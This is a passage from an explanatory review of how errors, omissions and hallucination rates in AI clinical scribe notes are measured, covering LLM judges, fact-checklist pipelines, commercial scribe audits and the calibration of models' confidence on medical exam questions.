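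MEDEC also contains no omissions, so it can be used to test how asking the judge to check for completeness affects its verdicts when nothing has been left out. The request raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC hardly changed (0.800 and 0.811), so the judge flagged more texts without getting better at telling sound ones from faulty ones.

The researchers repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the two kinds of error remained, with scores of 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. But on single notes, the Gemini judge that scored both faithfulness and completeness flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and only 2% of the clean ones. When every score below a perfect 10 counted as a flag, it caught 45% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged just under 10% of the clean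 ones. The researchers chose that threshold after the fact, and Gemini could not run with its reasoning fully off, so the improvement may not be due to the model alone. Still, a plain prompt that was useless with one model was somewhat useful with another, so the single-note results are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

Studies outside clinical notes have found the same weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on answer keys and found that they were six to seven times better at detecting wrongly inserted items than missing ones. In Fu and colleagues' AbsenceBench, models given both the original and the edited document were still far worse at identifying what had been removed than what had been added. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the attention mechanism, because a model cannot easily attend to a gap. When they marked where text had been removed, the models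 regained much of the lost performance. A model checking clinical notes cannot use this fix, because placing the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

Fox and colleagues cite one contrary result, from a study of mental-health chatbots. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) define hallucinations as confident statements that are factually wrong. SAC3, an existing detection method, found none of the hallucinations in their data and 16% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different task and to the use of F1, which depends on how common errors are. Omissions were nearly twice as common as hallucinations in the main dataset. That explanation seems right, because Hussain and colleagues' own classifiers did better on hallucinations (F1 of 0.72 and 0.85 on two datasets)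 than on omissions (0.59 to 0.64).

The small judges that Borisov and colleagues tested also did better on completeness than on hallucinations, but a judge can give a matching rating without finding the missing fact.

### Listing the facts first

A judge can check whether a note contains an invented examination by looking for that examination in the transcript, but if the note leaves out an allergy, there is no sentence to check. The solution is to list the facts established in the transcript and look for each one in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with questions that have definite answers, such as "Does the note record that the patient is allergic to penicillin?"

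Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that checks notes for omissions. A model without access to the note extracts about 39 facts from the transcript. The pipeline then removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge model checks whether the note contains each fact, and another model rechecks those marked absent. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing. On the planted errors, it caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and each flag listed the missing fact.

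Flagging a note when a single critical fact is judged missing catches more omissions than averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. On a smaller set of notes, the single-fact rule caught 20.6% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms. A threshold on the average, applied to the same verdicts, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

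The second version does everything in one request. While searching for better prompts, GEPA had produced one that instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one. The prompt performed poorly with reasoning switched off, because the judge could not work through these steps. With a large reasoning budget, and notes flagged if they scored below 10 in at least two of three runs, it caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it returned only a number and did not identify what was missing.

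Suppose that 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes omit something important. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 60 notes, 37 of them correctly, and the single prompt would flag 108, 55 of them correctly. The flags would be worth reading, but 113 of the 940 notes that the pipeline passed would still have an omission. That is 12%, compared with 15% before the check, so a clinician could not assume that an unflagged note was complete.

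A check for missing facts also can't replace a faithfulness check. An invented examination removes nothing from the note, so the coverage score stays the same. In the paired test, the pipeline scored only 0.66 on added or altered content, worse than any of the eight plain judges, while the single prompt scored 0.98.

### Real notes, and facts in the wrong place

The thresholds did not work on notes from real scribes. Fox and colleagues ran three of the checks on 261 notes from three commercial products. In their companion count of scribe errors, a panel of models had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

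| Check | Planted omissions: caught | False alarms | Real notes: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight plain judges | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

All three checks flagged more in the real notes than in the test set, including more false alarms, partly because real notes leave out more. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent per real note, against 1.1 in the test set, so some of the false alarms are probably omissions that the panel missed or did not count. When the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold to suit the real notes, it caught 32.2% with a 5.2% false alarm rate. That is about as many as the plain judge caught, with half the false alarms. However, the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes, which makes the single prompt's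 result look better than it should. They did not look for a better setting for the pipeline.

When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, its flags tended to name the missing fact. In 34 of these 45 notes, a flag named the fact that the panel had confirmed as missing. The researchers matched flags to omissions by shared words, and a stricter match lowers the number to 26.

When the note still stated the missing fact somewhere else, the pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught 4. Suppose the telephone note had recorded the penicillin allergy twice, once under "Allergies" and once in the plan, as the reason for choosing doxycycline. If the scribe drops the first entry, a check for any mention of the allergy will find it in the plan and pass the note, but a prescriber who looks only under "Allergies" won't see it.

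When someone reads the whole note, the judge is often right not to flag the omission, because the fact is still there. But people consult old notes by section, and in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section for the facts that belong there, but they have not yet tried this.

### How far to trust the study

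The researchers build commercial evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. They have published the test set, prompts and judgements, so others can check most of the work, but they have not published the text of the commercial notes.

The labels are a more serious concern because models wrote the fact lists, corrected the notes, planted the errors and verified the results. The pipeline also finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers made them, using the same model to extract the facts, so it may do better on this test than it would elsewhere. However, a cruder version of the method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did about as well in the paired test. On ten notes where the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, a physician who did not know which was which sided with the pipeline every time, but that physician is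 the study's lead author. The same physician also graded ten of the facts that had triggered flags. All ten seemed clinically material, but the physician considered only one critical at first and six after a second look. No independent clinician has confirmed that doctors would object to the planted omissions, which Fox and colleagues call the main open question.

The plain judges also scored lower because reasoning was switched off. On a subset of 151 pairs, a large reasoning budget raised one plain judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Adding the pipeline's list of facts raised it to 0.70, while the simpler version of the pipeline, which made a separate decision about each fact, scored 0.79. Reasoning therefore closed nearly half the gap between the plain judge and the simpler pipeline, and much of the rest seems to come from requiring a yes or no on every fact. With Gemini as the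 judge, the pipeline's detection rate on single notes was only slightly higher than a plain prompt's (22.1% against 16.5%), with false alarms at 2.1% for both.

### Who decides what belongs on the list?

Models already do the second half of the method, looking for a named fact in a text, well. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians at Stanford chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten models then voted on whether AI-written discharge summaries contained each fact. Agreement between the models' vote and the majority of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81 for one set of summaries and 0.75 for another. For the first set, the kappa between a single physician and the majority of the other six was 0.67. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026),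 clinicians agreed with 19 of 20 automatic decisions about whether a summary contained a given fact, but a sample that small shows only that the true rate is probably above three quarters.

The physicians' lists also showed how much a summary can leave out. By the models' count, summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt contained 48% of the key facts, and a more elaborate workflow raised this to 65%. But checking a summary against a list of three facts can't detect the omission of a fourth, and a hospital can't ask a physician to write a list for every patient.

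Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, were early in having a model write the list. They worked at Curai Health, a telehealth company, and studied the part of a visit note that records the patient's history. GPT-4 extracts the facts from the conversation, marks those missing from the note, and gives each a penalty for importance: 1 if critical, 0.5 if important and 0.1 otherwise. It also writes a list of possible diagnoses and groups the facts that support or contradict each one for the same reason. A fact that is alone in its group gets a uniqueness penalty of 1, and a fact that shares its group with one other gets 1/2. The score for the note adds up the larger penalty for each missing fact:

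omission score = sum over missing facts of max(importance, uniqueness)

In one example, a note about a tired, dizzy patient left out her low haemoglobin (1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three minor details (0.1 each), including a trip to Vermont, for a total of 1.8. The trip would matter more if a doctor suspected Lyme disease, and the uniqueness penalty is meant to catch such cases.

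Three doctors reviewed 330 facts and agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of its decisions about what was missing and 89.3% of its importance grades. The 89.3% is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade and could leave it unchanged. The method also ties importance to diagnosis, so it can underrate dangerous omissions. The most dangerous omission in the telephone note is a penicillin allergy, but the method could give it a penalty of 0.1 because the allergy does little to explain a cough.

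Without a transcript or record, the list is much harder to write. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot incomplete answers to patients' medical questions, where completeness depends on what the patient needs to know. Across three models and several kinds of prompt, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. As in the tests on clinical notes, adding examples to the prompt made the models flag more answers but didn't make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

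DeLucia and colleagues also tried checklists. When the models wrote their own, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing. With clinicians' checklists on another dataset, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had used GPT-4.1 and the same checklists to decide which answers were complete.

Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they often cited different omissions. GPT-5 Mini compared their reasons and found that they matched fully in 24.6% of these cases, partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop and which conditions make lifting unsafe. Rewriting the answer to fix only what the judge flagged would not have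 added the clinician's warning.

A hospital can also work out what a summary should include from decades of past summaries, which show what its clinicians chose to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 admissions at an academic medical center to train a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would carry over into the hospital course. For each new AI summary, the model picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely include, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

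Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of OmitEHR's suggestions and 33.2% of those from a system in which a language model judged the importance of every sentence. Both clinicians confirmed 28.4% and 6.8%, respectively. OmitEHR's advantage is large, but the clinicians agreed on only half of its omissions that either of them confirmed. The researchers also did not mix in any sentences that were unimportant or already covered by the summary, so we don't know how often the reviewers would have confirmed those.

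A model trained on clinicians' summaries will also learn to leave out whatever they habitually leave out. Lin and colleagues measured how many of the system's suggestions were right, but not how many omissions it missed. To count those, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission, which was beyond the study's resources.

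## Why do reported hallucination rates differ so much?

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this spread comes from real differences between models, prompts and tasks. But studies also count different things, use different units and give their reviewers different rules. Heydari and Alavi declined to pool the results in their review partly because definitions of hallucination varied so much.

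### A share of what?

The 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found is a share of sentences, but clinicians sign whole notes. If every sentence had the same 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of 30-sentence notes with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 = 0.36

"1.47% of sentences" and "36% of notes" could therefore describe the same scribe.

The 36% is only a rough guide, because hallucinations probably don't occur independently. A scribe that transcribes a drug name wrongly may repeat the error in the history, the medication list and the plan. The errors are then concentrated in fewer notes, so the share of notes affected is lower than the formula gives. The 191 hallucinated sentences counted by Asgari and colleagues could have been in as many as 191 of the 450 notes (42%) or, at about 29 sentences per note, in theory as few as seven.

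The errors were uneven across the 18 set-ups. One structured prompt produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes. When GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, it produced 54, or 28% of all the hallucinations in the study. Without that set-up, the rate would fall from 1.47% to about 1.1% of sentences (assuming its notes were of average length), and the formula would give 29% of notes instead of 36%. The 1.47% is an average over a series of experiments, some of which failed, so it isn't any product's error rate. In one of the 18 set-ups, clinicians seem to have written the notes for comparison.

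Other studies count claims, whole answers or errors per case, and some define hallucination more broadly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of AI advice in African primary care, reports hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). It defines them as "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information", which covers errors of correctness as well as faithfulness. In one case, the model called an oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level, where the air is thinner. A check against the clinician's note might well have missed this error, because the model had read the number correctly.

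### An audit of three commercial scribes

The Composo researchers who tested judges on omissions also counted errors in notes from three commercial scribes (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *One note in three*). In August 2026, they ran all three on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were mock consultations from PriMock57, 45 came from ACI-Bench, and the researchers wrote the other 40, including 30 with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Two scribes listened to replayed audio. The third received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation from different templates. One consultation yielded a note from only one scribe, which left 565 notes in all.

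The count had three stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times. In eleven of the readings it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and in the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model's own importance ratings removed 7,780 of these, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, each tried to refute every remaining candidate after reading the full note and transcript. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

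The panel upheld 618 candidates, about one in ten of those it reviewed. They were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3%.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to the question about allergies. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The next largest group, with 93 findings, was invented names and sexes. For example, one scribe recorded a patient's name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

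The 31.3% covers errors of every kind, so it is not a hallucination rate in the sense used here. Additions and wrong statements made up 63% of the findings, omissions 23%, and misplaced or irrelevant text 7%. The rest did not fit the classification scheme.

The reported rate also depends on the test conditions. None of the scribes had a patient record, which in a hospital would often supply the name and sex. If invented identities and dates are excluded, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%. The mix of consultations affected the overall rate even more. An error was upheld in 43.4% of the PriMock57 notes, 28.3% of the ACI-Bench notes and 17% of the notes from consultations that the researchers had written.

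The audit's findings can also be used to check the independence assumption. If the 618 findings had been spread across the notes at random, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31.3% did. Much of that gap arises because several of the twelve readings could report the same error. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. If these were spread at random, they would affect 37% of notes, only slightly above the actual share. Another way of grouping the findings leaves 352 to 529 errors, which would affect 46% to 61% of notes. The errors seem to cluster, but how strongly depends on what counts as one error.

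### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much of the count came from the review standard. They drew 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had the same model, Claude Opus 5, review the candidates again with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

The original instruction told the model to refute a candidate error if that was at all defensible or if it was in doubt. It excluded paraphrases, documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial. The new instruction asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The researchers call these standards "strict" and "lenient", but "refute" and "sign-off" would be harder to misread. The "strict" standard is strict about what counts as an error, so it finds fewer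 errors.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Upheld errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refute | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5, refute | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| Full panel, refute | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, sign-off | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.9 |

With the sign-off instruction, the model upheld 1,023 candidates, including all 121 it had upheld without the instruction and 902 it had rejected. This raised the share of notes counted as containing an error from 28% to 97%, and a company could truthfully report either figure.

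The choice of model also mattered, though less. Given the same instruction to refute candidates, GPT-5.5 upheld nearly twice as many as Claude and flagged about twice as many notes, even though Claude had proposed the candidates itself. The panel, which added GPT-5.5 and the tiebreak to Claude's verdicts, upheld only one percentage point more of the candidates than Claude alone, a difference that could be chance.

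The size of the eightfold increase should be interpreted with care. It partly reflects the low base of 9.3%, from which the share could have risen at most about elevenfold. The candidates also came from a search designed to propose too many, and only one model reviewed them under the sign-off instruction. None of this affects the main result, because the notes and the evidence were identical in both conditions.

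The instruction also changed which errors counted. The panel upheld 4.3% of candidate errors involving text under the wrong heading, while the sign-off reviewer upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is usually worth moving, but it is easy to defend because the information is in the note. Across the audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of candidate dose errors, 24.6% of candidate fabrications and 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note.

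The panel upheld omissions less often than fabrications, which helps explain why omissions were only 23% of the errors in this audit but between 54% and 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare it with. If the panel had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error. The earlier audits tested different products on different consultations, so the review standard may not explain the whole gap. The audit is closer to earlier work when measured by the share of notes with an omission. That share was 15.4% in the audit, counting only upheld omissions, and 18% in the pilot where physicians rated 356 of their own scribe notes.

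The instruction also changed how the products compared. The share of candidates upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the refute instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the sign-off instruction, and the two worse scribes swapped places. A hospital that ranked products by one such audit could choose differently after another audit of the same notes.

### Do clinicians side with the panel?

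Two clinicians each checked a separate sample of the panel's work without knowing its verdicts. One was a physician and an author of the study, and the other had no part in it. For each item, they were given the full note and transcript and judged whether it was a genuine documentation failure.

| | Upheld by the panel: judged genuine | Refused by the panel: judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
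| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The results for upheld errors are reassuring, but the samples are small, and the 95% interval for the independent clinician runs from 76% to 100%. The results for refused errors are less reassuring, because the clinicians considered all 13 genuine. The researchers had drawn these 13 from the 1,697 candidates that the panel rated important but refused. If most of the 1,697 were genuine, the true count of important errors would be several times the published 618.

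But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the researchers had not included any baseless flags. Clinicians who tend to accept whatever a checker flags would have given almost the same answers. Separately, the physician author reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, called none of them a real omission that the study should have counted, and abstained on two. These items differed from the ones the clinicians saw, and most showed only part of the note. The question also differed, so its wording may have influenced the physician much as it influenced the models.

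Fox and colleagues conclude that neither standard gives the true rate. That seems right for minor and arguable errors, because there may be no fact about whether they are errors, but it is less convincing for a halved dose, which is wrong under any standard. The 31.3% is best read as a low estimate for serious, checkable errors in these consultations. It would have been even more useful if the researchers had published a separate rate for errors that nobody would defend.

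### Is an inference a hallucination?

Much of the disagreement over standards concerns statements that nobody made but a clinician might infer, like the bronchitis in the telephone note.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, measured how much such statements affect the rate. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. A language model wrote notes from 100 transcripts of consultations in several specialties, and an LLM judge checked the claims in each note. The judge was originally prompted to mark anything not directly stated in the conversation as hallucinated, and it marked 35.2% on average. A revised judge, which accepted inferences that a trained clinician would draw, marked 9.1%. Human annotators marked 10.4%.

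The researchers conclude that the original judge was mostly penalising sound clinical reasoning. Their main example is a patient with burning pain after meals who has taken ibuprofen without food every day for six months. The clinician may never say "peptic ulcer", but a note without a working diagnosis would be little use to the next reader. A scribe tuned to score well with the original judge would leave out such diagnoses. The same judge would also show clinicians far too many flags on statements that most doctors would accept.

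The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The revised judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, and it compared each claim with facts from every section of the note. The original judge would have flagged a plan that mentioned a penicillin allergy even if the allergy was listed under the patient's history. Part of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% therefore came from correcting the judge's mistakes, which is a separate issue from whether inferences should count. Although 9.1% is close to 10.4%, the two rates could also come from flagging different claims.

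The case for the literal standard is that a reader can't tell an inferred diagnosis from one the clinician made. The clinician seeing the patient with the burning pain might suspect gallstones and have ordered a scan. If the scribe writes "likely peptic ulcer", the note attributes to the clinician an opinion they did not hold, and the next doctor may act on it. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator also distinguishes between stated and inferred diagnoses. It treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes the conversation.

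A standard that accepts inferences can also let real fabrication through. Invented findings are usually plausible, so checking for plausibility is a poor way to catch them. The revised judge had to flag any drug, dose or test with no basis in the conversation, any diagnosis that did not follow from the symptoms, and any contradiction. But it also had to accept standard summary phrases that suited the overall picture, such as "in no acute distress" for a patient with normal vital signs. "Chest clear" is a similar phrase, and it suits a patient with a mild cough. Whether the judge caught the invented examination in the telephone note would therefore depend on which rule it applied. The instruction to treat hallucination as the verdict of last resort would make it more likely to accept the phrase.

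A judge could report inferences separately, as Abridge's levels of support allow. The clinician could then confirm or delete each inferred diagnosis, and a buyer could see the hallucination rate under each standard.

### Looking for errors and confirming them

Clinicians find far fewer errors in a note on their own than they will accept when someone points the errors out. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, all of whom work for the vendor of the scribe they tested. The preprint compares AI notes with clinician-written notes for 385 paired consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without it found errors in 6.2%.

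Some of this fourfold gap could come from false alarms by the software, and some from errors the clinicians missed. The two rates alone aren't enough to determine how much comes from each. Having a clinician review the flags later would not fully settle this, because clinicians often disagree about whether a flagged error is genuine. Bergman and colleagues present the figures as a range without choosing between them, which is unusually candid for a vendor.

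The 1.47% reported by Asgari and colleagues is probably also too low, because their doctors may have missed some hallucinations. The doctors checked every sentence and had more help than an ordinary reader, since software highlighted the closest match in the transcript. But if they missed hallucinations at close to the rate that is possible given Bergman's figures, the true share of sentences with hallucinations would be noticeably higher.

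A hallucination rate is easier to interpret, whatever standard was used, when human-written notes are judged by the same standard. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's study in which reviewers answered a single yes/no question about whether a note contained hallucinations. The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians had written for the same encounters. The 20% suggests that the question also picked up things doctors routinely write, or that doctors make things up more often than one might expect. In either case, the difference of 11 percentage points describes the AI scribe better than the 31%, which on its own might make the scribe seem dangerous.

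In a similar comparison, Asgari and colleagues found that notes by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than notes by GPT-4. The three-scribe audit had no human-written notes, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than doctors.

### A tool inside the patient record

Most of these studies used mock consultations, but Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated a tool in use at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. The tool, Epic's IP Insights, summarises a patient's record for the clinician. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results of Bodanki and Capone's preprint.

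The researchers collected 706 summaries and built an automated detector that splits each summary into small units of content and checks them one by one. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it against physicians on five more. In the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units.

The 12% rate is eight times the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, but the units are smaller than sentences and the source is a long record instead of one conversation. The average summary had about 60 units and seven flags. Almost every summary could have contained a flag, so the percentage of summaries with at least one might be far higher than 12%.

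Yesil Science goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the tool "fabricated" nearly one in eight facts. The detector flagged those units, but nobody reviewed most of the flags. In the test on five summaries, the detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. If the same share of disagreements held elsewhere, the true rate would be about 8.7% if they were all false alarms, or about 14.8% if they were all misses. The real uncertainty is wider, because five summaries may not resemble the other 671. Also, if the true rate was 12%, a detector that flagged nothing would still agree with the physicians on about 88% of units.

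Two other results make the 11.79% harder to interpret. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes, so the rate depends on whether the summaries are checked against those notes or the whole record. The tool's summaries also changed between runs, with only 37.9% of 385 regenerated pairs having the same meaning. A rate from a single run therefore describes only that run's summaries, and a clinician who regenerates a summary may get different errors.

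### One in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold software for summarising patients' conditions to hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation concluded that its accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to explain what any such figure in its advertising meant and how it had calculated it, or else to have an independent auditor support the claim.

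If the advertised figure meant 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 sentences, about one in 3,300 summaries of 30 sentences would contain one. If it meant 1 in 100,000 summaries, the rate per summary would be 30 times lower. The company could also lower the rate by grading fewer errors as severe. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the hallucinations they found as major, and Fox and colleagues graded 77% of their findings as critical.

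A rate that low is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur fewer than once in 100,000 items, a company would have to check about 300,000 items and find no errors. Clinicians in the VeriFact study took nearly two and a half minutes per verdict, so at their pace this would take about 12,000 hours, even with only one clinician per item. Checking as many sentences as Asgari and colleagues did and finding no errors would only support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 4,300. Software could check 300,000 items quickly, but the errors it missed would then matter far more than the errors it was meant to count.

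Other advertised figures have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information. The vendor counted a gap as a defect only if it was major or critical, which readers can't tell from the percentage alone.

### What a published rate has to state

Hospitals increasingly need these numbers. Fox and colleagues note that NHS England tells organisations adopting AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but that no official standard specifies how to calculate it. Two suppliers could therefore both comply and report rates that can't be compared.

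In the three-scribe audit, 31.3% of notes contained at least one error of any kind, including omissions. The notes came from mock, simulated or invented consultations, and the scribes had no patient record. Models searched for the errors, discarded those they considered unimportant, and kept only those that a hostile reviewer could not explain away. Two clinicians checked 33 of the 618 findings. A reader missing even one of these facts could easily misjudge the scribes' error rate by a factor of two or more.

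A supplier should give the same details with its rate, starting with the unit, the definition of an error and the exact source that reviewers used. It should quote the reviewers' instructions in full, because a few sentences of instruction made the difference between 28% and 97% of notes. If a model did the reviewing, the supplier should name the version and report how many real errors it misses and how many of its flags are false. The supplier should also list the types of error that the review did not cover. The three-scribe audit did not check for mistakes in drug and code terminology or for stigmatising language, so its results don't show that the notes were free of them.

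An audit of 115 notes is too small to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points. In the sample of that size, the panel's rate of 27.8% had a 95% interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. Running the models on all 565 notes cost about $530, so a hospital could afford to repeat the count on its own consultations if it had approval to send the transcripts to outside companies. It could then apply the same instructions to every product and to notes written by its own clinicians.

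## Are models' confidence scores calibrated on medical questions?

A published error rate describes a whole batch of outputs, but a clinician reading one answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong. The easiest way to estimate this is to ask the model how confident it is, and it usually gives a high score. Researchers have tested these scores mostly on multiple-choice exam questions, which are easy to mark. Most models' scores are too high. They are also often nearly the same for right and wrong answers, which is harder to fix.

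### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

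A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that states 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but a clinician can't use its scores to decide which answers to check. A model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated but far more useful, because a hospital could soon learn that 98% meant a wrong answer. Developers can repair poor calibration by replacing each score with the accuracy they have observed at that score, but this doesn't help separate right and wrong answers that share the same score.

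The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 80 answers at 95% confidence, and 72 of those (90%) are right, a gap of 5 points. It gives the other 20 at 70% confidence, and 10 of those (50%) are right, a gap of 20 points.

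ECE = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score for the same 100 answers is 0.132, and lower is better. A change that improves ECE can worsen the Brier score. If the model gave all 100 answers a confidence of 82%, its ECE would fall to 0, because 82 of the answers are right. Its Brier score would rise to 0.148, because its confidence would no longer separate the safer answers from the riskier ones. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a model that gets more answers right can score better than one that is better calibrated. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of autoimmune blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better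 Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had a much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251).

### Six models, twenty specialties

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties, drawn from MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical exam questions. Each model first chose an answer and explained it. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question and the answer and asked the model for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain"), which they treated as a percentage.

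| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

The models rank differently on accuracy than on calibration. Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), though its lead over GPT-5 was much smaller than the variation between specialties.

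Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues therefore want developers to report calibration by specialty. That is sensible, but the threefold difference may have little to do with specialty, because the researchers did not control for question difficulty. Social and preventive medicine also had the lowest accuracy, and a model that gives about 95% confidence on every subject will have the highest ECE where the questions are hardest.

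With only 100 questions per specialty, chance also affects the ECE. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would typically show an ECE of about 0.02 if it gave every answer the same score, and more if its scores fell into several bins. The result for skin is therefore not far from what a perfectly calibrated model would show.

### Does an ECE of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

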